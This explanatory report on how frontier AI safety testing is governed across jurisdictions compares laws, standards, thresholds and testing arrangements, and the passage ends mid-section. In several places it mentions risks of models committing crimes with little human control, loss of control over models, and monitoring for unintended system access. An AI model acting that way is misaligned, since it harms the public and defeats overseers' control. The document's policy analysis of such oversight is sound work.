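# A governance stack for AI security and safety testing, and how it can work across jurisdictions

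## What a governance stack is

A governance stack is the set of laws, standards, tests, evaluators, reports and decisions through which governments get artificial intelligence (AI) models tested and act on the results. The term comes from software engineering, where a stack is a set of layers that each rely on their neighbours. It fits here because an aim such as "dangerous models must be tested" has no effect until a legislature makes it a duty, experts settle what counts as dangerous, a tester runs the test, and an official reads the report and makes a decision. The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build these models and sell them across borders, but most of the duties, testers and officials belong to a single country.

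### One model, several authorities

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model. Some cybersecurity customers got it that day and other paying customers were to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The authorities with an interest in that release need to know different things about it.

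The US government focuses on national security. Under a voluntary framework set up by an executive order of June 2026, developers offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Officials say they are looking for threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was voluntary and came with a disclaimer that it was not preclearance, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. American decisions can still affect customers everywhere. After an export-control order of 12 June required Anthropic, another American developer, to cut off foreign nationals, the company switched off its two most advanced models for all users.

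Constantin adds that the European Union has no pre-release check. Instead, its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists the factors that affect that risk: how capable the model is, how widely it spreads, how autonomously it acts, which tools it can reach, and whether users can remove its safeguards. The EU therefore needs an account of the risks and of what the provider did about them that is good enough to judge the provider.

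The UK AI Security Institute needs access to a model to test it. It tested Astra before release, but three weeks later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many other governments to want something simpler: confidence that appropriate testing happened before deployment, and a report when a model does serious harm inside their borders. Most governments are in that position. At a July 2026 United Nations session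 on how national approaches to AI can work together (*Thematic discussion 3*), the Costa Rican co-chair counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world.

These needs overlap a good deal. All of these authorities need to know whether Astra can break into a hospital's network. One careful measurement could inform all their decisions, depending on what happens between the measurement and each decision.

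### The basic terms

Safety testing measures whether a model can or will cause serious harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. For example, it would test whether Astra can help an attacker break into a bank's computers. Security testing measures whether a model, its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) and the systems around it withstand attack, such as an attempt to break into OpenAI's computers and steal Astra. Organisations' names don't reliably show which kind of testing they do, and the UK AI Security Institute runs many safety tests.

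An evaluation is a defined test, with tasks, a procedure and a scoring rule. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers both evaluation, which assesses capabilities, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, and red teaming, in which dedicated people look for weaknesses and chances for misuse. The difference matters when results from one jurisdiction are used in another. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but because red teams improvise, a failure to find one is hard for others to repeat or interpret.

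*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the most useful account of the term "standard". It treats a standard as the detailed requirements that give a legal principle practical content, and distinguishes it from the assessment procedure, which is the method for checking each requirement. People often confuse the two. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, can require a company to have a process for handling risk without specifying how to measure whether a model can design a pathogen.

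Conformity assessment means checking and declaring that a product, process or organisation meets a stated requirement. The developer may do this itself or pay an outsider. Accreditation is an authorised body's confirmation that the tester or auditor is competent. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an April 2026 dialogue among officials and experts published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes how Singapore came to need accreditation. The country's AI assurance sandbox pairs companies with outside testers for particular worries, such as discrimination in hiring, and uptake was strong enough that Singapore added an accreditation programme for the testers.

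A national AI institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI, such as the British institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute mainly produces measurements, and other bodies usually have the power to act on them. This can change, and participants in the Brookings dialogue gave the example of a safety institute that drifts from horizon scanning towards enforcement.

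### Three published models

Several authors have already divided AI governance into layers. Their purposes differed, and none focused mainly on testing frontier models.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, worked with Microsoft on *Decoding AI Governance*, which orders governance instruments by how abstract they are. Multilateral declarations are at the top and express shared values. Legislation is in the middle and identifies areas of concern, such as transparency. Industry standards are at the bottom and provide the operational detail. According to Tanner and colleagues, this "AI Governance Stack" grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025.

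Two further tools go with it. A map plots each instrument against its subject, so readers can spot topics with many laws but hardly any technical standards. "Anchors and hooks" trace how one instrument builds on another. For instance, the voluntary reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process can anchor work on risk management and also hook into the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act. The underlying assumption is that well-connected instruments can stay coherent without converging. If that holds, countries may not need identical rules.

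The 15 layers show the sprawl well, but they are of limited use for testing because they sort documents. Laws, codes and standards each have a place in them, but tests and their results do not, so someone could fill every layer and still not know whether anyone had tested Astra.

Agarwal and Nene get much closer to the laboratory. Their five layers run from law to certificate, and each has an owner:

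| Layer | Primary owner | Example from AI fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and policies | Governments, multilateral organisations | EU AI Act |
| Standards | Standards organisations | ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias |
| Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | IEEE P3198, still in draft |
| Tools and metrics | Academia, researchers, industry | AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit |
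| Certification | Developers, auditors | IEEE CertifAIEd |

The framework helps show where a step is missing. For example, a law may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method, so two honest assessors can reach opposite verdicts. Applying the framework to AI incident reporting revealed gaps at all five layers, from patchy legal mandates to the absence of any certification.

The paper calls these two case studies a validation, but they show only that existing instruments can fit into the five boxes, not that a government that filled the boxes would catch more problems. Fairness is also a relatively easy case for the framework. The Indian standard that the paper discusses covers only tabular data and supervised learning, where a tester can compute an agreed metric on a fixed dataset. A test for dangerous capability depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's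 full ability before measuring it, and a low score may only mean that the tester gave up early. The framework mentions outside auditors, but it has no layers for checking their competence, passing on confidential results, or accepting foreign ones. The paper lists international cooperation as a direction for future work.

A participant in the Brookings dialogue sketched the remaining model, a "value chain" that begins with public debate and passes through principles, regulation and standards to assurance and, where relevant, certification. The model is of interest for how each stage connects to the next. The EU's New Legislative Framework, a decades-old system for product rules, formalizes the connection between regulation and standards. The law sets what a product must achieve, and standards describe how to achieve it. Other jurisdictions do something similar less formally.

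Frontier testing often doesn't follow the order of this chain. The British institute was testing models with no statute that obliged developers to hand them over, and the American framework is voluntary. In both places evaluators started work before a legislature had written a duty, and whatever standard emerges will probably borrow from what they learned. The chain also stops at assurance, so it leaves out what happens when someone abroad reads the report.

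*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses the word differently, which can cause confusion. It divides the technology itself into three layers: infrastructure such as chips and data centres, models and protocols, and social uses. Under this scheme, SB 53 applies mainly to models and protocols, and the EU's rules for high-risk applications apply mainly to social uses. The scheme helps show what a rule is about but does little to explain how a test result reaches a regulator.

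### Seven layers for model testing

A governance stack for testing can use the progression from law down to measurement that Agarwal and Nene describe, but it also has to cover what happens after a certificate is issued. Seven layers are enough, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's input.

| Layer | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A public aim | An obligation on a named party, with a date and a consequence |
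| Risk standard and threshold | The obligation, plus knowledge of how harm could happen | A list of risks to test for, and the level of ability at which extra safeguards begin |
| Test method | A risk and its threshold | An evaluation that others could run: tasks, procedure, scoring rule, effort at elicitation |
| Evaluator | The method, and access to the model | Raw results from someone answerable for them |
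| Evidence record | Raw results, logs, the exact model version | A structured account of what was tested, how, by whom, with what result and what uncertainty |
| Exchange of information | The record, some of it secret | The parts that each recipient may see |
| Recognition | A foreign record, and grounds for trusting its maker | A decision to rely on it, to repeat some of it, or to set it aside |

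Concern about hospital networks, for example, might lead a legislature to require developers to assess serious cyber risk. A standard turns this requirement into a threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended network without human help. A test method provides practice networks and sets the number of attempts the model gets. An evaluator runs the test and records that the model succeeded in three out of ten runs with its safeguards off. A ministry in another country receives a redacted version of the record and has to decide whether the result justifies action under its own law.

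Security testing follows the same steps, but it examines the developer's systems, so the evaluator needs access to them. The record is more dangerous to share because it may describe a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed.

The table helps to locate gaps in real stacks. Britain has a capable evaluator, but if developers can refuse it access to the model, one of the two inputs to the fourth layer depends on their goodwill. The EU has the legal duty but relies on the provider for much of its evidence. The World Internet Conference found a similar imbalance when it assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, with data up to 31 August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only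 public information, so a government that doesn't publicise its testing would look worse than it is. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if setting up an office is easier than learning to test a frontier model.

### Four ways for two stacks to fit together

At the United Nations session, the facilitator compared AI governance to electricity. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but travellers' laptops still work because adapters and common standards connect the systems. The comparison is good but limited, because an adapter changes the shape of a plug without affecting whether a country permits the appliance. Speakers use four different words interchangeably when discussing these two issues.

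**Interoperability** is the ability of one system to use the tests, data and reports produced in another. Two systems interoperate if, for example, an evaluator in Nairobi can download a test set from Singapore's open-source Project Moonshot, run it, and get scores that a colleague in Singapore can understand without further explanation.

**Compatibility** means that one developer can meet different legal rules at the same time. If one country requires incident reports within three days and another within fifteen, a developer who always reports within three days satisfies both. But a developer could not comply with both countries if one demanded complete test logs and the other prohibited their export.

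**Harmonisation** makes the rules themselves the same, so both countries settle on three days. That saves effort, especially for small firms. But participants in the Brookings dialogue saw a risk that common rules would be only as strict as the least willing party accepts, and they wanted jurisdictions to be free to demand more.

Under **mutual recognition**, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's test results or certificates. A regulator that requires a cyber evaluation would accept a report from an accredited foreign laboratory instead of ordering a second evaluation. The dialogue identified common taxonomies, benchmarks and conformity-assessment procedures as the building blocks of mutual recognition, so it needs some of the interoperability described above. It also needs a good deal of trust.

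One participant in the same dialogue distinguished more sharply between interoperability and compatibility. The participant argued that interoperability belongs to the technical and semantic layers, where systems exchange and use information, and that compatibility is the right goal at the organisational and legal layers, where rules may differ for good reason and should be able to keep differing. These four layers match those in the European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, a chapter on digital public services. For an evidence record, the technical question is whether the file opens, and the semantic question is whether "success rate" means the same thing to the sender and the recipient. The organisational question is which office receives the file, and the legal question is what that office may do about it.

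Two countries' regimes can interoperate with different capability thresholds, but they must measure capability in the same unit. If one country counts solved tasks and the other counts hours of equivalent human work, nobody can compare their results. With a common unit, both governments can read the same report, even though one might want restrictions to begin when a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and the other might be content to wait for 60%. Negotiators who say that interoperability requires a single threshold are presenting a choice about how much danger to tolerate as a technical need.

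The opposite mistake is to turn a limit of today's tests into policy. Most evaluation covers only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, as the Costa Rican co-chair pointed out, and models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data. A rule that required testing only in the languages covered now would make that gap a policy that nobody had argued for.

Published usage goes against this participant's view. The Commission's model counts law as a layer of interoperability, and Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) apply the word to regulation in the title of their paper, *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*. *Interoperable AI Regulation* offers an explanation by describing interoperability as a "boundary object", a concept that lets different communities talk to each other even though each means something different by it. This ambiguity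 may help to get an agreement signed, but it is less useful when someone has to carry the agreement out.

The semantic layer also involves policy, which is a harder problem for the distinction. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the United Nations session about an attempt to have an AI model map regulations and standards onto one another. The mapping worked at a high level but failed in the details. On his reading, "transparency" in the ISO standard means that a model is explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the provider can produce evidence such as system logs. A shared definition cannot reconcile these meanings, because each carries a different duty. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic about a crosswalk (a table that maps one framework's requirements to another's) between the Hiroshima framework and its Southeast Asian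 counterpart. It showed far more in common than gaps, and he attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. But a technical committee has no authority to remove such differences. The name of the layer is therefore only a first guess at whether a disagreement is technical. It is safer to ask whether either government would give up anything it cares about, other than money, by adopting the other's version.

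## What national laws require

The first layer of the stack consists of legal duties. As of December 2026, the EU, California, South Korea and China impose them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government, the UK, Japan and Singapore mostly rely on developers to cooperate.

The table compares what each national law requires of a company with a new frontier model. Several laws use training compute as the trigger for their requirements, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training.

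| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who tests | Before release? | What goes to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Developer, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code of Practice | Signatories assess first; no official approval | Safety framework, model report and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
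| California | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer, by its own published method | Report due by release; no official approval | Framework and report to the public; incidents and summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Developer, by its own published method | Report due by release; no official approval | Framework to the public; incidents to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
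| South Korea | About 10²⁶ FLOP, combined with capability and social impact | Developer | Duty covers the model's whole life | Results to the Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China | A public service that could sway public opinion | Developer or its contractor, then officials | Yes | Security assessment and filing to the Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
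| US federal | Cyber ability, on a classified scale | Government | Yes, if the developer agrees | Access to the model, to the government | None |
| UK | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | If the developer agrees | Access to the model, to the institute | None |
| Japan | None specific to testing | Developer's choice | No duty | Information, if the government asks | None |
| Singapore | None specific to testing | Developer's choice | No duty | Nothing compulsory | None |

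### The binding laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU later delayed its rules for high-risk applications but did not change these dates.

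The Act leaves most of the details of how to carry out these duties to a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules up to June 2026 by an American think tank, explains that legislators wanted flexibility because the technology was so new. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still obey the Act but can show their compliance in other ways. Two companies under the same law may therefore send the AI Office different evidence.

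California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. CSIS gives January 2027, but that is the date for New York's law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. It does not specify any tests, so a developer that promised little testing could comply while doing little. The main criticism of the state laws in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a set of proposals from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that they do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. The group wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards and examine developers against them.

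In the statute, the $500 million revenue line separates heavier duties from lighter ones, although CSIS treats it as a condition for coverage. Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a basic report on it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only large developers, those above the revenue line, need a framework. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a model can become dangerously capable while only its developer's staff have access to it.

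Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act were stricter. The first version required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, and one version would have required developers to withhold high-risk models. According to CSIS, all three provisions were removed from the final text, which closely resembles California's law. Neither state can block a release because of a bad test result. Illinois has since passed a law requiring outside audits.

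South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must send the results to the science ministry. The government decides which systems qualify by a mix of compute, capability and social impact, with about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). A developer that neglects these safety duties risks a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone. The maximum fine is about $20,000, whereas in the EU a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $600 million.

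Chinese law bases a company's duties on how people use its model. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company can't launch the service until officials have accepted its filing. This duty does not apply to a model that stays inside a laboratory, however much compute was used to train it. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

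The details of the assessment come from the 2024 requirements for generative AI services issued by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. None of the other laws in the table comes with a pass mark like this, but most of the 31 risks concern harmful content rather than dangerous abilities such as hacking.

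China has other documents that deal with those abilities. GCSP says that TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP, and describes a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a Chinese safety organisation, that requires tests for extreme risks before release. These documents show that Chinese and American experts worry about many of the same dangers. They are guidance, though the article lists them alongside statutes as if they carried the same weight. A Chinese developer that skipped a pathogen test would breach the guidance without necessarily breaking any law.

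### Governments that rely on cooperation

The UK has no law that requires developers to test frontier models, and its AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful cases and advise the companies involved, but they cannot fine them. Singapore publishes guidance and testing tools and runs the assurance sandbox described earlier.

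Sector laws still apply in all three countries. For example, a British bank that uses an AI model has to answer to its financial regulator. But none of those laws gives a government the right to test the model itself before the bank gets it.

### The US federal government

The US government runs the most secretive tests in the table and has no statute requiring anyone to take part. The governing text is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring advanced cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

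A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. The government also helps choose the trusted partners who receive a covered model after the government's own period of access. GCSP describes that period as access before release, but the order's 30-day period ends earlier, when those partners get the model. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

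The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Some cyber tests are worth keeping secret because a published test can become training material for a model or a guide for an attacker, but a foreign regulator then can't tell what a model had to do to pass. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models before release, and CSIS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as covered.

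It is debatable how voluntary this is. ARI claims the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which would go well beyond anything in the June order. But the government has other powers. Only ten days after the order, it issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out its four layers:

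- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports

The Accord, which the president called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or certification process, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also does not specify what an auditor must test.

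After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each signatory had agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for the audits are ready. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

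Little else adopted since September affects testing. A new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Another executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and asked for a proposed new legal definition by late November. The order imposes no requirements on companies. If Congress adopted a new definition, however, it could change which products existing laws cover, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

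Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would still apply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December.

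Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. State legislators also object to a federal override. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, a Utah lawmaker criticised a proposal to suspend state rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

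### What the frontier rules share

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state laws and bills, the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses the model's risks, and takes steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures such as protecting the model's weights.

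According to CSIS, the frameworks agree on how to govern a model but disagree on which risks to govern. All the American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most have added loss of control over the model. The EU's Code also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

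The agreement is weaker evidence than nine separate endorsements would be, because CSIS traces it to a small community. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the Code and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing that bill. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. Similar authors would probably write similar rules whether or not the rules work. The comparison includes no Asian law or bill, and CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were absent.

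CSIS also doubts that the shared measures are enough. It cites a review in which the non-profit SaferAI rated every company's risk management as weak or very weak, with a top score of 34%.

### Different words for the same duty

California requires a "frontier AI framework", and the EU's Code requires a "Safety and Security Framework". In each document the developer explains how it identifies severe risks, when it will act on them, what safeguards it uses and how it protects the model weights. A developer can write one document that meets the stricter requirement on each point, and attach a crosswalk that shows each regulator where its requirements are covered. Neither California nor the EU has to change its law or accept more risk.

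The opposite problem, one word for different duties, is harder to spot. It affects "privacy" and "security" as well as "transparency", discussed earlier. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study of China, South Korea, Singapore and the UK, warns that "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. It suggests that developers disclose how a system was designed and how it works, and that each institution then judge those facts against its own principles. This is especially useful when nobody knows whether two standards differ in substance. If both institutions want the same facts and reach the same verdict, the standards probably differ only in wording.

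The study compared the four countries' objectives, regulators, ethical principles, binding measures, targeted frameworks, technical standards and key risks. It found that fragmented rules and a lack of global coordination hold back interoperability, and that countries in the Global South have had too little say in defining the term. It also found that governance is moving towards evidence and outcomes to complement broad principles. Its recommendations include a global benchmark for AI safety and security, and it describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented rules and identical ones.

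These findings have limited value for frontier testing because the study looked at self-driving cars, education and cross-border data flows, and its examples of AI risk include bias and privacy leaks. Two countries could agree about the safety of a driverless taxi and still have no common approach to a model that can break into a power grid. The study recommends closer cooperation with China and was funded by SenseTime, a Chinese AI company.

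### Different thresholds for the same risk

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is at five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. The company that trains it must do a full risk assessment under the EU's law but has no obligations for that model under California's. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count about 15 models between the two thresholds and only three above California's.

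This difference is easy to handle because both laws use the same unit, so a company can do one calculation for both regulators. The regulators would still need to agree on what to count, such as whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. A standards committee could answer that technical question.

The developer has to calculate a model's compute, because outsiders such as Epoch can only estimate it when the figure is private. CSIS concludes that California's law would in practice reach only OpenAI and xAI, because the only models Epoch lists above 10²⁶ FLOP are GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. That list leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the White House in April. Either Mythos became very capable with less compute than the law's threshold, or the list is incomplete, and an outsider can't tell which.

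The federal threshold is harder to reconcile with the others. It measures cyber ability, which is closer than compute to what governments care about, but the scale is classified. A foreign government can't convert its own results to that scale unless the US government shares the method.

### Different aims

TC260's requirements list 31 risks, including content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and content that damages the country's image. A model that freely answers questions on these subjects does badly on the Chinese test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took the opposite view in 2025, when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and counted the repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives as a fault.

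Engineers in China and the United States could agree on the questions, sampling and scoring software and get identical measurements, but the Chinese government would still prefer the score that the US government considers worse. No crosswalk or conversion can fix this, because the two governments disagree about what people may read, and one of them would have to change its position.

The EU's concern with fundamental rights is a milder case. An American state whose law leaves out this risk, such as California, does not forbid testing for it, so a developer can comply with both laws by doing the extra testing for Europe. But no measurement could establish that California should require the same test.

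A developer who wants to sell in both China and the West can train one model and release two versions, each with its own rules on political speech. Regulators then need to know which version a test result describes, since a refusal rate from the Chinese version would be useless in Europe. Both governments could still use a pathogen test of the shared underlying model, because their political disagreements don't affect whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

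## Risk-management standards and danger thresholds

A law can require a developer to assess and reduce serious risks without specifying how thorough the assessment must be or how much danger is too much. Risk-management standards describe who is responsible for the assessment, which steps to take and what to write down. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which extra safeguards or duties begin. If Astra breaks into a practice hospital network in three runs out of ten, a regulator can do little with that figure until someone has decided whether the rate is too high and what the developer must do if it is.

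### What the main documents require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for how an organisation handles AI, much as ISO 9001 is for quality. An organisation that follows it must write an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess and treat risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify omitting any of them. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation.

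The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the certificate is evidence only that it has put someone in charge and keeps records. Two developers could both earn the certificate even if one would release a model that the other would withhold.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is voluntary and comes with no certificate. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities. For a model that might attack hospitals, mapping would identify the likely attackers and victims, measuring would determine how often attacks succeed, and managing would include deciding whether to release the model. NIST explicitly leaves the framework's users to decide how much risk is tolerable. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with weapons, but sets no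 thresholds for them.

Thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, which developers write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, eleven cover the security of model weights, and eight describe conditions for halting development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A few companies were therefore already doing much of what those laws require.

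OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each danger it tracks. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that in August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach Critical for cyberattacks. It ran more evaluations and confirmed the result on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

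OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the result and decided which safeguards were enough. It put its own model in the top tier, so the framework had some force. But two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. The new monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing needs, which suggests how much can depend on where a company sets its own threshold.

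### Systematic standards and specific frameworks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. It concentrates on risk-management standards, such as ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and mostly leaves aside ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of that standard.

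Under the standards, an organisation identifies risks, analyses how likely and how severe they are, compares the results with its criteria, and treats the risks it finds unacceptable. Developers' frameworks mostly begin with a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they give little detail on how a company would notice a danger that isn't on the list. They rely heavily on model evaluations to analyse risks. Several also mention threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could use a model's abilities to cause harm, but the companies rarely publish the results.

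The frameworks also include useful practices that the standards lack. Some companies run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous ability and start a deeper evaluation only if they find them. Some give a model extra tools during testing, so the results reflect what people could build with it later. Outside testing and channels for reporting incidents are also more common in the frameworks.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the standards are systematic but abstract and slow. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the interval for IEC standards ranges from three to 12 years. Companies' frameworks are specific to frontier risks, but each company decides what to include. They recommend combining the two. Their memo compares documents, so it can't establish whether a company manages risk well in practice, and they acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they publish.

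### Why thresholds resist comparison

In aviation, a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,155 years of continuous flying. Engineers everywhere can understand this threshold. It covers both severity and likelihood, so they can compare an engine fault with a wing fault.

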